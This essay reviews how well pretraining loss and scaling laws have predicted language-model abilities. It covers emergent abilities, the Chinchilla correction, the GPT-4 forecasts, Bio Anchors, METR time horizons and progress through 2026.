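nostalgebraist's own view was that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. The way researchers calculate the loss gives some reason to expect this. Because the penalty is a logarithm, raising the probability of a correct token from 1 to 2 percent lowers it by 0.69, exactly as much as raising the probability from 50 to 100 percent. Training therefore puts a lot of weight on a model's worst weaknesses, and most skills should creep up from a low level.

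To check, nostalgebraist used the question about the second US president, which small models had failed in Henighan and colleagues' test. Several models received a list of presidents with their dates and predicted the next name. The smaller models' first guess was often wrong, but the right name was often among their top ten.

This view came with a forecast that larger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI published in September 2026 shows that the forecast was wrong about AI. How wrong it was about the effect of a falling loss is less clear, because labs no longer rely on next-token prediction alone.

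### Finnveden's extrapolation

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to measure the link between loss and ability directly by plotting the scores of all eight GPT-3 models against each model's loss.

Tests differ in how well a model can do by guessing, so Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (best possible score − chance)

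A model that gets 40 percent on a four-choice test has a normalised score of 20 percent, because it has gained 15 of the 75 points between chance (25 percent) and a perfect score. Finnveden averaged these normalised scores within 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. Kaplan's laws then gave the compute needed to reach each loss, and the price of computing gave the cost.

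Plotting the scores against model size would have been simpler but misleading, because OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed for efficient training. The small models therefore scored unusually well for their size, and a line drawn through their scores would have understated what a larger, efficiently trained model could do.

Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion. Finnveden thought scaling alone would more likely than not achieve them with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020 prices. Better software and five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce this to $1 billion to $10 billion.

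Finnveden's "crucial assumption" was that loss predicts test scores no matter how a model reached that loss. A small model trained on a lot of text should do as well as a large one trained on less, if their losses match. Later work mostly supports this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses match, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. Researchers can't use this finding alone to predict what those abilities will be.

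The method also assumes that the tests measure something important. Finnveden doubted that even perfect scores would be much evidence of whether a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas. Some categories also didn't follow a line. Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling words stayed flat and then rose sharply. Finnveden's explanation was that these are narrow tasks, which are easy once a model has learned how to do them. Arithmetic had also distorted OpenAI's overall average, because it supplied 10 of the tests, about twice as many as a typical category. When Finnveden gave every category equal weight, the rise in the average sped up much less towards the end.

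### Smooth averages and sudden skills

If most useful skills behaved like arithmetic, Finnveden's lines would be little help. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an Anthropic paper, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) thought this kind of surprise was a general feature of large models. The loss is predictable enough to reduce the risk of investing in a bigger model, but nobody can say beforehand exactly what the model will do. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day. Any one skill affects only a tiny part of the loss, so the skill can change quickly while the total loss barely changes.

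Like GPT-3 in arithmetic, DeepMind's language model Gopher did much better at its largest size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25 percent, versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. Some abilities also go unnoticed until somebody happens to try them. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything.

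In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Typically, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. They applied the term to techniques too. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, helped with maths problems only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

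The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, but Chinchilla did well with 70 billion because DeepMind trained it on more text with a similar amount of compute. This fits the idea that loss matters more than size.

The most instructive case may be the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored at chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads in only one direction, and they suggested training a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that also reads in one direction, later beat chance on the same test. So scores that stay at chance as models grow are weak evidence that further scaling won't help. They don't show that it will help either, and Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance.

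### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability p<sup>10</sup>. The loss on each step is −log p, as in training.

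| Accuracy on each step | Loss per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy on each step rises by ten points from one model to the next. The first two rises add less than 3 points to the chance of finishing the task, and the last two add 89. The whole last column can be predicted from the accuracy on each step, but someone who saw only that column would think that the first three models couldn't do the task at all and that the ability then appeared suddenly.

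Longer tasks make the effect more extreme. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, janus calculated that a model with 90 percent accuracy per step would finish a 100-step task about 0.003 percent of the time. With 99 percent accuracy, it would finish 37 percent of the time, and with 99.9 percent, about 90 percent of the time. nostalgebraist replied that writing a page of text also takes many steps, yet models' writing had improved gradually. One odd word rarely ruins a page, and even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time. So the effect appears only when one mistake ruins the whole task and accuracy is rising through the range where small gains greatly change the chance of finishing.

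The results on addition fit this explanation fairly well. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models got more of the digits right, even when the whole answer was still wrong. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

But a rough calculation from GPT-3's scores suggests that the scoring method doesn't fully explain the jump even in arithmetic. On three-digit sums, the models with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 0.9, 8.4 and 80.4 percent right. If a correct answer takes three correct digits, and mistakes in them are independent, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of each score, or about 21, 44 and 93 percent. For the smallest model in the series, it would be about 13 percent. Accuracy per digit would then have risen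 by 8 points as models grew more than fiftyfold, and by 23 points when they next doubled in size. The digits surely aren't independent, so the figures are only approximate, but the improvement still clearly speeds up with size.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the argument. They checked six tasks with sudden jumps in score and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that still scored near chance. They thought this gradual improvement was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. The falling loss also gave them no way to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise sharply.

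Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They replaced accuracy with two measures that give partial credit: the probability the model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability the model gave each choice and the correct value, which is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Both measures still began to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain level.

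*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports another explanation, from Lu and colleagues. They think supposedly emergent abilities combine few-shot learning, memory and knowledge of language. That would make the abilities less mysterious, but not necessarily easier to predict.

The dispute has ended in something like a compromise. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and inside models during training. The jumps matter to users even when the choice of measure explains them. An accountant has no use for a program that gets 80 percent of the digits right, so a model that starts getting whole sums right has become more useful, even if its accuracy on individual digits improved gradually.

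### How often test scores follow the loss

Sudden jumps are only one way for a test score to depart from a smooth trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had measured models on 46 tasks, and asked how many followed a curve of the form

y = a × e<sup>cx</sup> + b

where y is the score on the task and x is the perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to read.

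Small choices by the researchers also affected the results. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that set up the questions slightly differently. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections of web pages followed the same line on a sentence-completion test, but when they measured it on computer code, one group scored much better than the other at the same loss. A lower loss is therefore a much more reliable sign of progress within one family of models than between two labs that train on different text.

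The 39 percent figure probably understates the link over a long stretch of progress. On one reading test, a group of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, while a group with a wider range of losses did. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is much easier to see than the difference between two small research models. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

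The 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, which has two of the same authors, gives some support to that hope. Small models are very sensitive to the settings researchers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, it couldn't detect the scaling law for loss. The law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. So some of the disorder in earlier results may have come from badly tuned small models. But the paper also reports that scores on useful tasks stay irregular in some cases, even with carefully chosen measures.

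Some critics doubt that the tests measure capability, so even a perfect fit would not satisfy them. Gary Marcus complained that GPT-3 wrote fluently without knowing what it was talking about, and a loss that rewards likely-sounding text could fall just because a model writes more fluently. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, an essay in the form of a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer, extends the complaint to exams like MMLU. One question is who was president when Bill Clinton was born, and the sceptic is not impressed that a model trained on the internet has memorised the answer.

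Patel's believer replies that memorization can't be the whole explanation, since training a model on computer code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language. That is decent evidence that a model can learn something general by lowering its loss. It also means that both the loss and the kind of text matter.

### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Even a reliable link between loss and ability would be of little use if the trend in loss were about to end, and the trend line can't show whether it is. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s when chip makers decided that higher speeds cost too much for too little benefit. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because airlines cared more about fuel. Improvement in language models could also level off if good training text becomes too expensive or customers prefer small, cheap models.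 Models might also learn only the kinds of task that appear in their training text, so more text would stop helping once it covered them all.

These examples show that a trend can stop, but we can't use them to predict when this one will. Computers kept improving after clock speeds levelled off, so progress can continue even after one trend ends.

Curves can also break when their causes change. In the 1960s, economists relied on a curve that linked low unemployment to high inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps worked out why the relation held, and Friedman correctly predicted that it would fail in the next recession. Anyone extending the curve without a theory would have missed this. Extending the scaling laws carries the same risk, since in 2020 nobody had a good theory of why they held.

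Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the related question of whether smooth progress in the technology leads to smooth effects on the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected that it would. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. Specifically, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year.

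Yudkowsky answered that one can always find something that changes continuously, but that this continuity often doesn't matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced hardly any power. AlphaGo contained little new technology, but it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the planet.

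Christiano explained the chimpanzees by saying that evolution hadn't selected them for usefulness. He argued that features nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, but AI companies will work hard on usefulness, so he expected it to rise fairly steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano gave a reason why AI might differ from evolution without showing how effort turns into ability.

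In ordinary training, labs directly improve only the loss, and skills such as arithmetic and translation are by-products. Christiano's rule therefore implies that the loss should improve smoothly but some of these skills may not, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the loss alone. Under the same rule, progress in a skill should become steadier once a lab starts to train directly for it.

Branwen argued the point about by-products further in a later discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. Another commenter had charted results on the Penn Treebank and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend, which made the excitement seem overdone. Branwen replied with an imaginary interview in which a forecaster can say exactly how low the loss will go but cannot say when a model will be able to hack computers, which ability will come next, or how much money the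 next improvement will earn. Branwen thought the smooth line was probably the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps.

Yudkowsky agreed and called the usual reasoning a "shell game". He said that abilities jump, someone finds a smooth trend underlying the jumps, and everyone is then supposed to expect abilities to improve smoothly too. Christiano objected that forecasters usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, as Finnveden had done. He offered to make predictions about benchmarks, jobs or spending on AI, and asked Yudkowsky for better measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky replied that the important milestones are hard to define even after they have been reached.

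Another participant found it a bit suspicious that the abilities said to jump were so hard to measure, and mentioned a Google chatbot whose ratings from human judges had improved almost linearly as its loss fell. Yudkowsky and Branwen were right that the loss can't be used to predict when a model will cross a particular threshold. They gave much less reason to think that most abilities jump, and the chatbot ratings and most of Finnveden's categories are evidence against it.

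### The price of a small improvement

Even if lowering the loss reliably makes models more capable, it may take too much compute and data. Toby Ord objects that the returns are poor, and under Kaplan's law ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent. Patel's sceptic roughly extrapolates that a model that could reliably write a scientific paper would need 10<sup>35</sup> operations, about 300 billion times what GPT-3 took, and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist.

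The usual reply is that a small drop in loss can make a model much more useful. Branwen gave the example of the Penn Treebank, where a model at 0.95 bits per character was a "laughable toy", one at 0.90 was still largely useless, and one at 0.80 was useful. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the loss by 11 percent, which by Kaplan's law takes about ten times the compute. Ord would call that a poor return, but a company might well be happy to spend ten times as much to turn a useless product into a useful one.

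A small drop in loss can mean a large improvement on long tasks. When a model's accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, its loss on each step falls by only 0.009, but the share of 100-step tasks it finishes rises from 37 to 90 percent. A step in a task isn't the same as a token of web text, so nobody can calculate such gains from the training loss. Still, the percentage change in loss is a bad measure of how much more useful a model has become.

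The reply's weakness is that Branwen could say which abilities came with a loss of 0.80 only because GPT-3 already existed. The curve doesn't guarantee that the next 11 percent improvement will add as much, and it would add very little in nostalgebraist's bad scenario, where the important abilities appear only when the loss is just above its floor. Patel's believer argues that there is plenty of room to keep scaling and find out, since a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost less than 1 percent of the world's yearly output. In December 2023, Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right.

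## How well did forecasts based on the trend turn out?

Nobody can score Patel's 70 percent probability of AGI by 2040 yet, but many narrower forecasts based on the scaling trend can now be checked. The forecasts of loss were very accurate. Some forecasts of how fast compute and algorithms would improve were too high and others were too low, and most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to labs on how to allocate their compute proved wrong within about two years.

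### Bigger models or more text?

Labs largely followed the 2020 advice to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG range from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, yet each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked the advice by training more than 400 models (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). In one of their three methods, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't learn enough from their text and larger ones used up the compute before seeing enough text. They repeated this for nine compute budgets and found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.49. The other methods gave 0.50 and 0.46. So model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate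 as compute increases.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule on a large model, Chinchilla. It used the same training compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run. The researchers acknowledge that this was only one comparison at large scale, but the result was convincing.

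The DeepMind team blamed Kaplan and colleagues' error on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Labs usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and took the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. Runs planned to end at those points would have reached lower losses, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

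That explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent for the best model size on one of their two datasets:

| Change to the 2020 method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
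| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each model size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was as much text as the smallest models should have used in total, so they needed extra text to finish the warm-up. Lowering the learning rate, which DeepMind had offered as the explanation, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

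Pearce and Song agree that the learning rate matters little, but they attribute more of the error to how parameters were counted. They trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In the table above, counting accounts for less than half of the gap. In both papers, though, the error came from small models, where details that hardly matter at GPT-3's size distort the measurements.

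DeepMind's correction also contained a mistake. The equation from its third method implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the equation again and got about 20. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit raises the estimated floor on the loss from 1.69 to 1.82, which no longer matches the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had guessed from where their trend lines crossed.

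We can use the corrected equation to estimate the effect of the bad advice. It gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3 percent lower, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. If GPT-3's training text behaved like DeepMind's, OpenAI could have reached the same loss with about 60 percent of the compute. That is a lot of wasted compute, but it doesn't much change the case for the trend. GPT-3 fit a trend based on models that were trained in a similar and somewhat wasteful way, and a better training method led to a trend with lower loss for the same compute.

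### GPT-4's loss and coding score

The next public test was GPT-4, and this time OpenAI made its prediction from much further away. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the lab trained a series of small models and fitted the equation

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

where c is the floor that Kaplan's original law had lacked and b is negative. None of these models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data.

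The lab also predicted an ability. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. Given many attempts at a problem, a model has a pass rate, and OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C<sup>−k</sup>

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions for each group before training finished. For the group it shows in detail, the prediction was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and was very accurate. The predictions for four of the other five groups were nearly as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

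This is the best evidence so far that a lab can predict a useful skill and not only the loss. But the method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because it extrapolates the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. It therefore leaves out the kind of ability that was hard to forecast in the GPT-3 paper, such as three-digit addition, on which small models scored close to zero.

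OpenAI admitted in its GPT-4 report that some abilities remained hard to predict. One test, Hindsight Neglect, measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at it, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well. GPT-4 also scored in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 percent, and the report includes no advance prediction of that result.

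### How fast did the inputs grow?

To predict when models will reach a given loss, a forecaster needs to know how fast compute will grow as well as how loss falls with compute. OpenAI's 2018 estimate that compute was doubling every 3.4 months was a poor guide to that growth. It implies a 200,000-fold increase over five years, while the growth measured after 2020, about 3.6-fold a year, implies only a 600-fold increase.

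Cotra's Biological Anchors report made a more careful forecast and missed in the other direction. It estimated how much compute transformative AI would need from a weighted set of biological comparisons, including one with all the computation nervous systems have done over evolution. It then projected the growth of effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast date is when projected effective compute reaches the estimated requirement.

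Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the projection with what happened. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI to grade a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. The first figure in the table follows from the two below it:

| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
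| Raw compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap. Most of the rest seems to come from labs' longer training runs, which the model did not include.

The algorithm estimate rested mainly on one paper's measurement of the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because she thought transformative AI would be harder to advance than performance on a narrow test. Even the paper's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been much too slow. Alexander attributes the error to the fact that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left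 to find, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty.

Small differences in yearly growth compound quickly. Effective compute grew about 140,000-fold in five years, compared with the 600-fold growth the model predicted. At the predicted rate, that growth would have taken more than nine years.

Cotra said in the original report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. At the time, nostalgebraist pointed out that this part rested on a single paper about image classifiers, though mainly as an aside in an argument about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, later objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for rates like that of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

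With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 as the date for AGI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was bad. But because AGI hasn't arrived, the corrected date has only been shown to match current opinion, which may be wrong.

### Exam scores and Branwen's predictions

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had 73 competitive forecasters predict the best scores that AI would reach on several tests. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the MMLU forecasts with their own results, and GPT-4 later took the same exam:

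| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| Forecast for June 2022 | 57.1% |
| Gopher, December 2021 | 60.0% |
| Forecast for June 2023 | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% |

Chinchilla beat the 2023 forecast 15 months early, and results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, also far exceeded the forecasts. The forecasters were skilled and had money at stake, but they still expected too little progress. We'd expect this error from people who assume a trend will slow down, though they could not have predicted exam scores from the scaling laws either. More compute also doesn't explain all of the surprise, since Chinchilla used no more than Gopher.

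Branwen did better by trusting the trend, at least about technology. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, contains predictions for the following two years, and Branwen later added verdicts in brackets. Branwen expected someone to get around to generating music, and two start-ups did. Branwen judged the prediction that deep learning would take over the analysis of tables of data "largely true". The best of the predictions was a tentative one that mathematics might be close to a sudden advance, because language models were getting better at both code and step-by-step reasoning.

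Branwen predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and they all rushed to compete with it. Branwen calls this the most important wrong prediction and says nobody could have foreseen it. Other predictions are still undecided. One was that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, but researchers mostly dropped that line of work.

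These grades warrant some caution because they are self-assigned. Branwen also gave no probabilities and left several predictions ungraded, including one that self-driving cars would make no major progress.

### When loss and ability came apart

In late 2024, the press reported that labs were getting less than they had hoped from larger runs of pretraining, the next-token prediction stage that the scaling laws describe. Outsiders had little data to check these reports against until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code.

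Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, four years of the earlier progress takes OpenAI about seven months.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as proof that pretraining never stopped working. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the slow years. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the slow years don't count against the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, not time. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not compute, so it can't show whether gw is right.

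Abilities improved even when pretraining loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks, and training makes the reasoning behind its successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute because it happens when someone uses the model, not during training.

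The 2020 scaling laws don't cover either of these. Kaplan, who co-wrote them, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. He still considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

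Test-time compute also changes who pays. Ord, who had called the returns to pretraining poor, has also analysed the cost of test-time compute. A lab pays for training once and can spread the expense over every user, whereas long reasoning costs money each time a user asks a question. A system with a high score may therefore be too expensive for most work.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. In December, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

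### Time horizons, the new trend line

People who want a single chart of AI progress now tend to cite METR's time horizons instead of loss. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which was about nine seconds for GPT-3.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and faster in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

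In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to forecast the best AI system's time horizon at the end of the year. The best system then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. As with Biological Anchors, she had extended a real trend and then found it was getting steeper.

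The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that took people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), fairly describes the problem.

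The slope of the trend line seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Estimates of individual horizons were much less reliable and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps along the trend line may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period when time horizons doubled quickly may partly reflect systems crossing an easier stretch of the scale.

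The most serious objection is that METR's curve overstates the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of the curve with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap had been growing. The extrapolations are based on tidy test tasks, while the company figures come from messy projects, so the curve may be accurate for the tests but still a bad guide to when AI could run a project alone.

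### What AI can do in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can do far more on tightly specified jobs, and Cotra lists a web browser and a compiler among the programs they have written. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Both proofs came decades before the median date that conference authors gave in 2024.

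AI is weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This pattern is unsurprising because reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell success from failure.

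AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

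A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that speedup to AI researchers. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning a year later. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027, since a one-time boost wouldn't keep compounding.

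### Which scaling hypothesis does this support?

The weak version, in which scale is the main driver but new ideas still matter, fits this record best. By Epoch's figures, raw compute supplies slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and better algorithms supply the rest. Alexander writes that improvement since 2020 has come from compute, but by the numbers in the same review, algorithms contributed almost as much. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 also supports the weak version, because o3 scored 22 points higher with hardly any change in pretraining loss.

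If "scale" includes larger pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and thousands of agents working together, the strong version of the hypothesis rules out much less than it did in 2020, when the evidence for it was a curve of pretraining loss. A defender could answer that none of this required a new paradigm, since transformers and reinforcement learning both existed before 2020 and labs made them work by spending far more on them. That answer has some merit, because the break with deep learning that Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened, as Alexander notes.

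The GPT-3 team came closer than most forecasters to predicting what happened when it suggested reinforcement learning as a way past the limits of training models only to predict text. It is still uncertain whether those limits are real. If gw's account is correct, OpenAI barely scaled its pretraining during the two years when reasoning models took off, so nobody knows how capable a much larger model trained only to predict text would have been.
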